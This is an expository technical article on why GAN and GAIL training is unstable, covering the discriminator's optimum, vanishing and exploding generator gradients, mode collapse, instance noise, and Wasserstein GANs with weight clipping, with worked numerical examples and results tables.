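# Unstable adversarial training, Wasserstein GANs and discriminator rewards in imitation learning

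## How discriminators train generators and policies

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained together to produce samples resembling a given collection of data, such as photographs of faces. One network, the generator, turns random noise into a sample. The other, the discriminator, takes a sample and outputs the probability that it came from the real data. The discriminator is trained to separate real samples from generated ones, and the generator is trained to produce samples that the discriminator scores as real. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) applied it to imitation learning, where a robot or software agent learns a task from recordings of an expert. In the paper's algorithm, GAIL, the discriminator compares the learner's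 behaviour with the expert's, and its score becomes the reward for reinforcement learning. GANs soon became known for unstable training, and much of the research since then has been on making it more stable.

### The GAN game

Write z for the random noise, G(z) for the generated sample and D(x) for the probability that x is real. The discriminator's weights move so as to increase

V(D, G) = E_real[log D(x)] + E_noise[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

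and the generator's weights move so as to decrease the same quantity. E stands for an average, and the logarithms are natural ones. The first term is high when real samples get probabilities near 1, the second when generated samples get probabilities near 0. One network's gain is the other's loss, which makes this a minimax game.

In practice, training alternates between k gradient steps for the discriminator, on fresh batches of real and generated samples, and one step for the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues used k = 1. They argued that training the discriminator to completion before every generator step would require too much computation and, on a finite dataset, would lead to overfitting.

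It still pays to ask what a fully trained discriminator would look like. Hold the generator fixed and consider one point x at a time. Its contribution to V is p_real(x) log D(x) + p_gen(x) log(1 − D(x)), where p_real and p_gen are the densities of real and generated samples. Setting the derivative to zero gives

D*(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_gen(x)).

Suppose the data are handwritten digits, half of them 1s and half 7s, but the generator's output is 90% 1s and 10% 7s. If we ignore differences between images of the same digit, the best possible discriminator, D*, outputs 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9) = 0.36 for a 1 and 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) = 0.83 for a 7. It isn't certain about either digit. Its output is a ratio of densities, and a value below 0.5 means the generator makes that digit too often.

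Now put D* back into V. The denominator p_real + p_gen is twice the average distribution m = (p_real + p_gen)/2, so each of the two logarithms sheds a log 2, and what remains is

V(D*, G) = −log 4 + 2·JSD(p_real, p_gen).

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is ½KL(p_real‖m) + ½KL(p_gen‖m), where KL(p‖q), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p/q) over samples from p. The JSD is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it never exceeds log 2, about 0.69. For the digits, V is −1.18, which is 0.20 above −log 4, so the JSD is half that, 0.10. When the discriminator is optimal, a generator that lowers V also lowers the JSD, and both reach their minimum when p_gen equals p_real and D is ½ everywhere.

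Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that training converges to that point, but only under conditions that practical training does not meet. The discriminator must reach its optimum before each generator step, and the step must change the distribution p_gen directly, whereas in practice it changes the generator's weights. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the game is therefore nonconvex in the generator's weights and nonconcave in the discriminator's, so the classical conditions for global convergence do not hold. In their 2014 paper, Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged this gap and pointed to the good performance of such networks in practice.

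### What the generator learns from

The generator never receives real images and learns only from gradients backpropagated through the discriminator, D. In *Image Generation Models*, Shirvani (2026) writes the update as the slope of D with respect to the sample, multiplied by the change in the sample as the generator's weights change. For an image, the slope gives how much D's score would change if each pixel were slightly brighter. The generator's weights then shift to move the pixels in the direction that raises the score.

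Early in training this signal can be very weak. A new generator produces noise, and the discriminator soon gives its samples probabilities near 0. The discriminator's raw output, before it becomes a probability, is the logit, log D − log(1 − D), and when D is near 0 the loss log(1 − D) barely changes with the logit. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested that the generator minimise −log D(G(z)) instead. With respect to the logit, the original loss has a slope of size D and the replacement a slope of size 1 − D, so at D = 0.01 the replacement is 99 times as steep. Both losses have the same fixed point, and −log D became the usual choice, although Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, found that it too becomes unstable as the discriminator improves.

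A different failure is mode collapse, where the generator stops producing whole kinds of sample found in the data. In the digit example, the 7s would disappear. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues called an extreme case "the Helvetica scenario" and attributed it to training the generator too long without updating the discriminator. Each generated sample's loss depends on that sample alone, so against a frozen discriminator the generator gains nothing from variety and does best by turning every noise vector into the single highest-scoring image. Once the discriminator learns to reject that image, the image's score drops, and the generator may switch to another one.

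The objective also penalises omissions fairly lightly. Arjovsky and Bottou point out that KL(p_real‖p_gen), the divergence that maximum-likelihood training minimises, becomes extremely large when the generator misses part of the data. For a generator that makes only 1s, it is infinite, while the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.22. One early remedy, minibatch discrimination, gives the discriminator features that measure how close together the samples in a batch are, so it can easily spot a batch of near-copies.

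Many later fixes for unstable training limit how steep the discriminator can get, a constraint called Lipschitz continuity. A function f is K-Lipschitz if |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K·|x − y| for every pair of inputs, and the smallest K that works is its Lipschitz constant. If the function is differentiable everywhere, this means that the length of its gradient never exceeds K. The function 3x has constant 3, while x² has no Lipschitz constant because it keeps getting steeper. The sigmoid, the S-shaped function that turns a logit into a probability, has constant ¼. Replacing its input x with 100x raises the constant to 25, so the curve climbs from near 0 to near 1 within a narrow band and is almost flat on either side. A discriminator can take the same shape when real and generated samples lie close together without overlapping.

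### Why imitation wanted a discriminator

In reinforcement learning, an agent at each step is in a state (such as the joint angles and velocities of a walking robot), takes an action (such as applying torques at the joints), receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. The policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards along a run, usually with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, a little below 1, for every step of delay. In imitation learning, the agent observes no reward and has only the expert's recorded states and actions.

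The obvious way to use such recordings is behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning to predict the expert's action in a given state. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, still treat it as the field's foundational approach. Its weakness is that the agent trains on states the expert visited, but the states it meets later depend on its own actions. If a cloned driver drifts towards the verge, it gets a view of the road that the demonstrations never contained, because the expert never drifted, and this makes another error more likely.

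*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard bound for cloned policies. If a cloned policy errs with probability ε on the expert's states and each step has a cost between 0 and 1, its total cost over T steps can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε, and on some problems the excess does grow quadratically. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, a run would contain 0.1 errors on average if errors stayed isolated. If the first error leaves the agent lost until the end, the average is about 5 bad steps, and the bound allows 10. The paper's remedy, DAgger, has the expert label the states that the learner reaches. This can reduce the growth to linear when the expert could recover quickly from a mistake, but it requires an expert who is available during training.

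How fast compounding error grows with the length of the task depends heavily on the setting. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth, even if it can query the expert. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that cloning with the ordinary log loss achieves linear growth if the expert is deterministic and neither its policy nor any policy in the learner's class changes between time steps. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed smooth, stable control problems in which any smooth, deterministic imitator makes errors in execution that are exponentially larger, in the length of the task, than its errors on the expert's data.

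That is a worst case. Foster and colleagues used behavior cloning on a simulated walking robot, also with continuous actions, and saw no growth in error with the horizon. Simchowitz and colleagues also found that policies that commit to several actions at a time largely avoid the problem. Compounding error is therefore less universal than the imitation papers of 2016 assumed, though it remains a serious threat in robot control. The exponential bounds all concern learners that never try out actions in the environment, so they don't cover GAIL, which does.

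### One iteration of GAIL

Behavioural cloning fits π(a|s) on the expert's states. GAIL fits something larger, the occupancy measure:

ρ_π(s, a) = π(a|s) · Σ_t γ^t · P(s_t = s | π).

The occupancy measure ρ_π(s, a) is how often the policy π reaches state s and takes action a there, with later visits discounted by a factor of γ per step. Multiplied by 1 − γ, it is a probability distribution over state-action pairs. The expected return under a reward function r is the sum of ρ_π(s, a)·r(s, a) over all pairs, so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same expected return under any reward function. An agent that matches the expert's occupancy measure therefore performs as well as the expert without needing to know the expert's reward function.

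A discriminator can compare occupancy measures from samples alone. Baram, Anschel and Mannor (2016), in *Model-based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, split the optimal one into two parts. With D as the probability that a pair came from the expert, the odds are

D/(1 − D) = [π_E(a|s)/π(a|s)] × [p(s|π_E)/p(s|π)],

where π_E is the expert's policy. The first ratio asks whether the expert would have acted this way here, which is roughly the question behind cloning. The second asks whether the expert would have been here at all. On the verge the second ratio is tiny, and the score is low even if the steering at that moment is sensible.

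One pass through Ho and Ermon's loop goes as follows. (Their own D is the probability of *non*-expert behaviour. The steps here reverse it.)

1. Collect behaviour. Run the current policy in the environment and record the state-action pairs, 50,000 per iteration on the harder tasks in the paper.
2. Update the discriminator. Take a gradient step that raises the average of log D(s, a) over the expert's pairs plus the average of log(1 − D(s, a)) over the policy's. This is the GAN loss with behaviour in place of pictures.
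3. Compute rewards. Each pair that the policy produced earns −log(1 − D(s, a)), which is 0.11 at D = 0.1, 0.69 at D = 0.5 and 2.30 at D = 0.9. Other formulas are possible and have different side effects.
4. Update the policy by reinforcement learning on those rewards.

The last step uses the policy gradient, the average over recorded pairs of ∇_θ log π_θ(a|s)·Q(s, a), where θ is the policy's weights and Q(s, a) is the expected discounted sum of rewards from that pair onwards. The larger Q(s, a) is, the more strongly the update pushes up the action's probability. If one action scores D = 0.5 and leads to pairs that score 0.2 and 0.1, its rewards add up to 1.02, ignoring the discount. If another action scores only 0.4 but leads to pairs that score 0.6 and 0.7, its rewards add up to 2.63, so the update favours it. Cloning can't make this comparison because it trains on each step separately.

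Estimates of this gradient are noisy, so Ho and Ermon updated the policy with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one step. They also fitted a value network, which predicts returns, to reduce the noise. With an optimal discriminator, the loop minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, minus an optional bonus for randomness in the policy. As with GANs, though, the discriminator in step 2 is never optimal.

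Their 2016 experiments used simulated robots and demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each. The experts were themselves policies that TRPO had trained on the true reward. Average scores, where higher is better:

| Task | Demonstrations | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
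| Reacher | 4 | −11 | −67 | −4 |

GAIL's advantage over cloning was largest when demonstrations were scarce. With 25 demonstrations, cloning scored 3,384 on Hopper, close to the expert. On Reacher, where an arm must move to a target, cloning beat GAIL with 4 demonstrations. Although GAIL could learn from few demonstrations, it needed a lot of practice. The Humanoid runs took 1,500 iterations, or 75 million recorded steps, and Ho and Ermon reported that GAIL generally needed about as much practice as training the experts from the true reward.

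### Slope and value

GAIL uses the same loss as a GAN, with the policy as the generator, but the policy learns from the discriminator differently. A GAN generator receives the discriminator's gradient, because backpropagation runs from the discriminator's output through the sample into the generator's weights. In GAIL, backpropagation cannot follow that path, because the policy samples its actions from a distribution and the next state comes from an environment whose equations the learner does not have. *ADAIL* (2020) notes that differentiating through the environment step is often intractable. The discriminator's output therefore enters the policy gradient only as a scalar reward, and the agent has to find out by trial which actions lead to higher rewards.

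Some designs narrow the gap. Baram and colleagues rewrote the random action as a mean plus scaled noise, so that derivatives could pass through it, and trained a second network to predict the next state. Together, these changes let the discriminator's slope flow back along a whole trajectory. On Hopper with 4 demonstrations, the method scored 3,670 against GAIL's 3,614, but both scores are at the expert's level, so the comparison is little help in judging whether the slope improves learning. *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods* (Pfau and Vinyals, 2016) compares GANs with other reinforcement learners that do send a slope to the policy, but that slope comes from the value network. If the reward comes from a discriminator, the value network learns from the discriminator's outputs, but the discriminator's own slope still doesn't reach the policy.

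A generator learns from the discriminator's slope and a policy learns from its values, so different defects harm them. Suppose a discriminator is flat within each of two regions, with D = 0.1 in the first and D = 0.6 in the second. A generator with samples in both regions gets a slope of zero at every sample and does not move. A policy that visits both gets rewards of 0.11 and 0.92, and the policy gradient shifts it towards the second region. If D were 0.1 in both regions, a policy whose runs all have the same length would get no learning signal either.

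## Why a good discriminator can give useless gradients

The discriminator in the last example was flat by assumption, but Arjovsky and Bottou argued in 2017 that a well-trained discriminator tends to be flat anyway. In theory, an optimal discriminator's loss, which is V with the sign reversed, should equal 2 log 2 − 2·JSD, and that is above zero whenever the real and generated distributions overlap. But in practice, if the generator stays fixed and the discriminator trains to convergence, the loss goes to zero. The JSD must then be at its maximum, log 2, even if the generated images look good.

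### Two thin surfaces

A generator might turn 100 random numbers into a 64 × 64 pixel colour image. The image is a list of 12,288 numbers, or one point in a 12,288-dimensional space. Because the generator computes all of them from only 100 inputs, its possible outputs form a thin surface in that space, much as a sheet of paper forms a two-dimensional surface in a three-dimensional room. The sheet has no volume, so a point chosen at random in the room has zero probability of landing on it.

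This needs a proof, because a low-dimensional input does not guarantee a low-dimensional output. A Peano curve, for example, is a continuous line that passes through every point of a square. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that networks built from ordinary layers can't raise the dimension in this way. A network of rectifiers, which replace negative numbers with zero, is linear on each of finitely many pieces, and a linear map never raises the dimension. Smooth increasing functions such as the sigmoid can bend a surface but can't raise its dimension either.

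There is no such proof for the real data. Arjovsky and Bottou relied on earlier evidence that natural data concentrate near a low-dimensional surface. This assumption is plausible for images, since almost every random array of pixels looks like static.

Two such surfaces usually overlap very little, if at all, just as two curves drawn on a page usually cross only at isolated points. To share a whole segment, the curves would have to match exactly along it, and the slightest random shift would break the match. Arjovsky and Bottou generalised this by showing that if each surface shifts by an independent random amount, then with probability 1 the two either miss each other or cross in a set of lower dimension than either. For example, two sheets of paper cross along a line, which has no area. As long as neither distribution concentrates probability on the crossing, almost no samples fall there.

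In high dimensions the surfaces usually don't meet. After random shifts, two surfaces of dimensions m and p miss each other with probability 1 whenever m + p is less than the dimension of the space. The 100-dimensional surface above would miss even a data surface of 12,000 dimensions.

### A perfect discriminator with no slope

If the two surfaces are separated by a gap of width δ, a discriminator D can equal 1 within δ/3 of the data surface, equal 0 within δ/3 of the generated one, and fall smoothly in between. Its loss is zero, the lowest possible, but its gradient is also zero at every sample, real or generated, because D is constant around each one. If the surfaces cross, a similar construction works everywhere except at the crossing.

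When the real and generated data lie on surfaces that don't overlap, the JSD is exactly log 2 and both KL divergences are infinite, however close the surfaces are. If the real data lie on one line and the generated samples on a parallel one, the JSD is log 2 (about 0.69) whether the lines are a metre or a millimetre apart. It drops to zero only when they coincide. A generator can therefore close most of the gap without changing its loss.

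An actual discriminator only approximates the perfect one, so Arjovsky and Bottou also bounded the gradient that an approximate one can supply. For the original loss,

‖∇_θ E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]‖ < M·e/(1 − e).

Here θ is the generator's weights, and e is larger than the approximation error at every input, defined as the difference between D and D* plus the difference between their slopes. M² is an upper limit on the average squared size of the matrix of derivatives of the generated sample with respect to θ, so M limits how strongly the weights affect the output. The proof uses the chain rule, which gives each sample's contribution to the gradient as the slope of D, divided by 1 − D, times that matrix. At a generated sample, D* and its slope are both zero, so the slope of D is less than e and 1 − D is more than 1 − e.

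With M = 10 and e = 0.01 the gradient is below about 0.1, and with e = 0.001 it is below about 0.01. A discriminator ten times closer to perfect gives the generator a tenth of the signal, at most. A poorly trained discriminator, on the other hand, gives a poor estimate of the JSD's gradient, so the user has to find a workable amount of discriminator training by trial. (A policy rewarded by a near-perfect discriminator would have a related problem, with almost the same reward for everything it did.)

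High accuracy alone doesn't make the bound small, because e includes the discriminator's slope. A discriminator can classify every sample correctly and still be steep near the generated ones.

Adversarial models still have this problem. In *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a discriminator with the same shape, steep between the two supports (the regions where each distribution puts its probability) and almost flat around the generated samples. They note that their earlier adversarial models needed gradient penalties, altered discriminator inputs and discriminator resets to cope with it.

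### What the −log D loss does instead

The usual replacement loss, −log D, strengthens the signal from clearly fake samples without changing its direction. *Self-Adversarial One Step Generation via Condition Shifting* (2026) gives one formula for both losses. When the densities overlap and the discriminator is optimal, each generated sample moves along the gradient of log p_real − log p_gen. The losses differ only in the weight on that step, which is D* for the original loss and 1 − D* for the replacement.

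Arjovsky and Bottou worked out what the second update minimises. Split the loss in two:

−log D = −log(D/(1 − D)) − log(1 − D).

With D fixed at its optimum, the first part has the gradient of KL(p_gen‖p_real) and the second the gradient of −2·JSD. The −log D update therefore descends

KL(p_gen‖p_real) − 2·JSD(p_gen, p_real).

This is the reverse of the KL divergence that maximum-likelihood training uses, so it swaps the penalties for the two kinds of mistake. The generator that makes only 1s has an infinite forward divergence but a reverse divergence of just 0.69. A generator that makes both digits correctly, but whose output is 1% letters, has a forward divergence of 0.01 and an infinite reverse divergence. So −log D penalizes implausible images heavily and missing ones lightly, which fits GANs' reputation for sharp samples and poor variety.

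The minus sign in front of the JSD is harmless, although Arjovsky and Bottou saw it as a fault because it pushes the distributions apart. In *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization*, Shannon, Battenberg and colleagues (2020) showed that the whole expression equals 2·KL(m‖p_real), where m is the average of the two distributions. This is never negative and is zero only when the distributions match. For the generator that makes only 1s, it is 0.26.

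Shannon and colleagues also pointed out that the two losses have the same fixed point only if the generator can reproduce the data exactly. When they fitted a single Gaussian to a mixture of two, the original loss settled near the minimum of the JSD, and the −log D loss settled near the minimum of this other divergence.

These results assume overlapping densities. If the distributions lie on separate thin surfaces, the reverse KL is infinite and its gradient is meaningless. For that case, Arjovsky and Bottou modelled the discriminator's error as white noise, with independent Gaussian errors in D and in its gradient at every point. The gradient of −log D is −∇D/D. D* and its gradient are zero at generated samples, so only the errors remain, and each coordinate of the update is one zero-centred Gaussian divided by another.

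Such a ratio follows a Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped but has tails so heavy that its variance is infinite. The update is enormous whenever the denominator is close to zero. Larger batches don't help, because the average of independent Cauchy variables of equal width is as wide as one of them. Clipping the updates doesn't help either, because the distribution is symmetric about zero, so the clipped updates average to zero.

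Arjovsky and Bottou themselves call the theorem's assumption that the two errors are uncorrelated "too strong", and they concede in a footnote that averaging noise that is independent at every point needs more careful mathematics. The model also makes D negative half the time, where log D is undefined. For an actual network, the variance can't be infinite, because the gradient of −log D with respect to a sample is never larger than the slope of the logit, which is finite. The logit can become very steep, though, so the theorem is better evidence that updates may be large and erratic than that they carry no information. The survey *Stabilizing Generative Adversarial Networks* (Wiatrak, Albrecht and Nystrom, 2019) similarly reports that −log D eases vanishing gradients but adds oscillation.

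### A fresh discriminator against a frozen generator

Arjovsky and Bottou tested both losses on a DCGAN, the standard convolutional GAN of the time. They trained it for 1, 10 and 25 epochs (passes through the training data). At each point they froze the generator, trained a discriminator against it from scratch and measured the gradient the generator would have received.

The new discriminator's accuracy reached 1, sometimes in fewer than 50 iterations. This happened even after 25 epochs, when the samples looked remarkably good. Under the original loss, the gradient shrank quickly, by up to five orders of magnitude in 4,000 discriminator iterations. Under −log D, the gradient grew and the curves became noisier, except with a DCGAN that had already converged, where the gradient did not grow. Updates with the larger gradients made the images noticeably worse.

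The two losses fail in opposite ways when the discriminator is close to optimal. The discriminator seldom gets that close in ordinary practice, because training updates the generator again after one or a few discriminator steps.

### GANs that trained anyway

DCGANs had been producing convincing images since 2015, using the −log D generator loss and no constraint on the discriminator's slope. Anyone who claims that the generator gets no usable gradient has to explain these results.

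Fedus, Rosca and colleagues (2017), in *Many Paths to Equilibrium*, pointed out that much of the criticism applied only to the original loss, which few people used. They also tested the parallel-lines case. The data lay on one line, and the generator, which could only produce points on a line, started on a parallel one, where the JSD has no slope. With −log D, the generator still moved onto the data. They attribute this to −log D amplifying the small differences that remained in the discriminator's almost flat output. Five discriminator updates per generator update caused no vanishing gradients. With 100, the fit was worse than with 1, 5 or 10, so the warning about overtrained discriminators partly held here too.

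Franceschi, de Bézenac and colleagues (2021), in *A Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective of GANs*, identified two gaps in the theory. First, it ignores that the generator's update treats the discriminator as fixed. The update follows the discriminator's slope at the samples, which can be nonzero even where the JSD is constant. Second, the discriminator's loss depends only on its outputs at the training samples, so two discriminators that agree at those points have the same loss even if their slopes differ. The loss alone therefore doesn't define the slope, which also depends on the network's architecture and training. They modelled the discriminator as an infinitely wide network, which makes the mathematics of training tractable, and proved that its slope is then well defined.

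I find no conflict between this and the theorems once the theorems are taken as existence results.

 A perfect, flat discriminator exists, but a real network need not end up close to it.

GANs are also hard to train for reasons other than a flat discriminator. In *Adversarial Flow Models*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that training diverged when they switched to a standard transformer. They attributed this to the loss not specifying which image each noise vector should become, which lets the generator drift among the infinitely many assignments that produce the right distribution. Adding a loss term that favours the assignment that moves each noise vector the least made training much more stable, though they also kept gradient penalties.

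Their 2026 follow-up changed the discriminator. The generator predicts the direction in which to move a partly formed image, and its score is the rate at which the discriminator's output changes along that direction. This score is linear in the generator's output, so even an optimal discriminator supplies a gradient. Training worked without gradient penalties with 16 discriminator updates per generator update, but diverged with 8.

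### Adding noise to the inputs

As a remedy, Arjovsky and Bottou suggested adding random noise to every real and generated image before it enters the discriminator. Sønderby, Caballero and colleagues had already proposed this in *Amortised MAP Inference for Image Super-resolution* (2016), calling it instance noise. The noise spreads each thin surface across the whole space, so the two distributions overlap. The optimal discriminator's output changes smoothly between them, and the JSD falls gradually as they get closer. In theory, one can then train the discriminator to completion without losing the gradient.

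A one-dimensional case shows how much depends on the amount of noise. Put all the real data at 0 and all the generated samples at 1, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to both. The optimal discriminator's output at 1, and the strength of the pull towards 0 there, are:

| σ | D* | Pull under log(1 − D) | Pull under −log D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 100 |
| 0.25 | 0.0003 | 0.005 | 16 |
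| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.495 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

With little noise, one loss has almost no gradient and the other has a huge one, but with a lot of noise the discriminator can hardly separate the two clouds. Lin and colleagues describe the same problem for images. Any amount of noise makes the supports overlap in theory, but a small amount leaves so little probability between the surfaces that the discriminator can still form a sharp boundary there. A large amount makes the generator learn a blurred version of the data. The best amount of noise depends on the distance between the surfaces, which changes during training.

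The usual compromise is to start with more noise and reduce it during training. Sønderby and colleagues, who trained a GAN to sharpen low-resolution ImageNet photographs, lowered the noise's standard deviation from 0.1 to 0 and could not train stably without the noise. They considered label noise a poor substitute. Randomly flipping some of the "real" and "generated" labels makes every discriminator's loss worse by about the same amount, so many very different discriminators remain almost equally good. As the noise shrinks, the original problem returns, and *On Stabilizing Generative Adversarial Training with Noise* (2019) warns that the instability may return too.

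The generator's gradient also has to pass through noisy samples. The discriminator trains on noisy clouds, in which the generator's exact surface has zero probability, so training does not penalise the discriminator's errors on that surface. If the generator were scored on its clean samples, it could exploit those errors and find meaningless images that score well. When both networks train on noisy samples, the gradient of the original loss is the gradient of twice the JSD between the two clouds.

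Matching the clouds is only useful if it brings the clean distributions together. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that it does, using the Wasserstein distance W, the least average distance that probability mass must be moved to turn one distribution into the other:

W(p_real, p_gen) ≤ 2√v + 2C·√JSD(noisy real, noisy generated).

Here v is the average squared length of the noise vector, and C is the diameter of a ball containing all the noisy samples. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so it has to be clipped. The first term bounds the Wasserstein distances between the two original distributions and their noisy versions, which are at most √v each. The second bounds the distance between the two noisy distributions, because no probability mass has to move further than C and the JSD limits how much has to move. Reducing the noise shrinks the first term, and training the GAN on noisy samples shrinks the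 second.

The bound is loose for images. For 64 × 64 colour images with pixel values from −1 to 1 and noise of standard deviation 0.1, its first term is about 22 and C is at least 222. If the JSD between the clouds is 0.10, the bound still allows W to be as large as 162, although the largest possible distance between two images is only 222. To guarantee that W is at most 30, the JSD would have to be about 0.0003.

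## The Wasserstein critic, weight clipping and gradient penalties

Adding noise lets a GAN reduce the Wasserstein distance indirectly, through the JSD. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) dropped the JSD and trained the generator to reduce the Wasserstein distance directly. The method, known as WGAN, replaces the discriminator with a critic, a network that gives each sample an unbounded score instead of a probability. The scores yield the distance only if the critic's slope stays within a limit, and most later changes to the method concern how to impose that limit on a neural network.

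### Moving probability mass

A transport plan γ specifies how much probability mass to move from each point x of one distribution to each point y of the other. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance moved under the cheapest plan:

W(p_real, p_gen) = min_γ E_γ[‖x − y‖].

*From GAN to WGAN* (Weng, 2019) gives an example with four piles of dirt in a row. They hold 3, 2, 1 and 4 shovelfuls and have to become piles of 1, 2, 4 and 3. The total distance is smallest when two shovelfuls move from the first pile to the second, two from the second to the third and one from the fourth to the third. Each of these 5 moves takes one shovelful to the next pile, so the average distance over all 10 shovelfuls is 0.5 piles.

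Suppose the real data lie on a vertical line segment and the generated samples lie on an identical segment shifted sideways by θ. All the mass has to travel at least |θ|, and moving every point straight across achieves this, so W = |θ|. The JSD is log 2 at every non-zero offset. (The definition in the WGAN paper omits the factor ½, which would give 2 log 2, but the paper reports the standard value.) For a generator that controls only θ, the Wasserstein distance therefore has a slope of magnitude 1 at every non-zero offset, while the JSD has a slope of 0.

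The Wasserstein distance is also easier to bring to zero than the JSD. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that whenever the JSD between a sequence of distributions and a target goes to zero, the Wasserstein distance does too, but the converse is false. At an offset of 0.001, the Wasserstein distance between the two lines is only 0.001, yet a discriminator could still separate them perfectly.

### From a transport plan to a critic

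Searching through all transport plans is hopeless for distributions of images. A theorem called Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality replaces it with a search through functions:

W(p_real, p_gen) = max_f ( E_real[f(x)] − E_gen[f(x)] ),

where f can be any 1-Lipschitz function. Half of the theorem is easy to prove. For any plan γ that matches real points x with generated points y, and any 1-Lipschitz f,

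E_real[f] − E_gen[f] = E_γ[f(x) − f(y)] ≤ E_γ[‖x − y‖],

because f can't change by more than the distance between its inputs. Every such f therefore gives a lower bound on the cost of every plan. The harder half is that the best f and the cheapest plan give the same number. For the two lines at an offset of 0.5, let f be minus the horizontal position, measured from the real line. It scores 0 on the real data and −0.5 on the generated samples. The difference is 0.5, the cost of moving every point straight across, so this f is optimal.

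The critic is a neural network that serves as f. Without the Lipschitz limit the difference would have no maximum, because multiplying all the scores by ten would multiply it by ten. If the scores themselves were limited to between −1 and 1 instead, the best critic would give 1 to one line and −1 to the other. The difference would then be 2 at every non-zero offset, which is the same problem as before. The exact value of the slope limit matters less, because with K-Lipschitz functions the maximum is K·W, which rescales the generator's gradient without changing its direction.

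Arjovsky and colleagues proved that W is a continuous function of the generator's weights θ if the generator's output is continuous in θ and the samples lie in a bounded space. Suppose the weights change from θ to θ′. One valid transport plan moves each old sample G_θ(z) to G_θ′(z), the new sample from the same noise. The Wasserstein distance between the old and new generated distributions is therefore at most the average of ‖G_θ(z) − G_θ′(z)‖, and W can't change by more than that. For ordinary feedforward networks with Gaussian or uniform noise, W is also differentiable almost everywhere. The JSD and the KL divergences lack these guarantees, as the parallel lines example shows.

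A second theorem gives the gradient:

∇_θ W = −E_noise[∇_θ f*(G_θ(z))],

wherever both sides exist. Here f* is an optimal critic. At a maximum, small changes in the critic have no first-order effect on the difference in scores, so the formula can treat the critic as fixed. For the parallel lines with θ above zero, f* scores each generated sample at −θ, and the formula gives a slope of 1, as it should. An optimal critic pulls with strength 1 at any separation, and the method has no noise level to choose.

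The formula requires an optimal critic, so a better critic gives a more accurate gradient. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore argued for training the critic to optimality, without the usual worry about overtraining. In their example with two one-dimensional Gaussians, the fully trained discriminator became flat, but the critic converged to a nearly straight line with a usable slope everywhere.

### The WGAN algorithm

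In practice the algorithm stops well short of an optimal critic. One round goes as follows:

1. Draw 64 real samples and 64 noise vectors, and turn the noise into generated samples.
2. Change the critic's weights to increase its average score on the real samples minus its average score on the generated ones.
3. Clip the weights: set any weight above 0.01 to 0.01 and any below −0.01 to −0.01.
4. After five such critic updates, draw 64 new noise vectors and change the generator's weights once, to increase the critic's average score on the new samples.

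The losses contain no logarithm, and the critic has no sigmoid at its output. Clipping every weight to a fixed range enforces the Lipschitz limit, because the slope of the whole network then can't exceed some K, which depends on the range and the architecture. Training the generator doesn't require knowing K.

Both networks use the RMSProp optimiser with a learning rate of 0.00005. RMSProp divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size. Arjovsky and colleagues found that training sometimes became unstable when they trained the critic with Adam, a more common optimiser that also carries momentum over from earlier updates. As the loss blew up, Adam's steps usually pointed against the current gradient. The researchers suspected momentum because the critic's task changes each time the generator does.

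"Wasserstein GAN" (2017) made two main claims, both based on generating 64 × 64 images of bedrooms. The first was that the critic's loss tracks image quality. With two combinations of networks, the estimated distance fell as the images improved. With a third, training failed and the estimate stayed constant. With standard GANs, the corresponding estimate of the Jensen-Shannon divergence often stayed near log 2 or rose while the images got better. Before this, researchers had to look at samples to know whether training was working. However, the paper compared the curves and images only by eye, without a numerical measure of quality. The loss also can't be used to rank models with different critics, because each critic scales the distance by its own unknown constant K.

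The second claim was that WGAN trains more stably. "Wasserstein GAN" compared it with a standard GAN on three generators: a DCGAN, a DCGAN without batch normalisation and with a constant number of filters, and a network of four fully connected layers. Both methods trained the ordinary DCGAN successfully. The standard GAN failed to learn with the modified DCGAN, and with the fully connected network it collapsed to a few kinds of image. WGAN produced recognisable samples with all three generators, and the paper reported no mode collapse in any WGAN run.

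*Wasserstein GAN* also argues that training the critic to optimality makes mode collapse impossible, since collapse comes from optimising the generator against a fixed discriminator. But the paper's algorithm updates the critic only five times per generator step, which doesn't make it optimal, so the argument doesn't cover that algorithm. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists mode collapse among the problems that the Wasserstein objective does not remove. It adds that the game remains nonconvex and that nothing guarantees a neural critic will find the optimal function.

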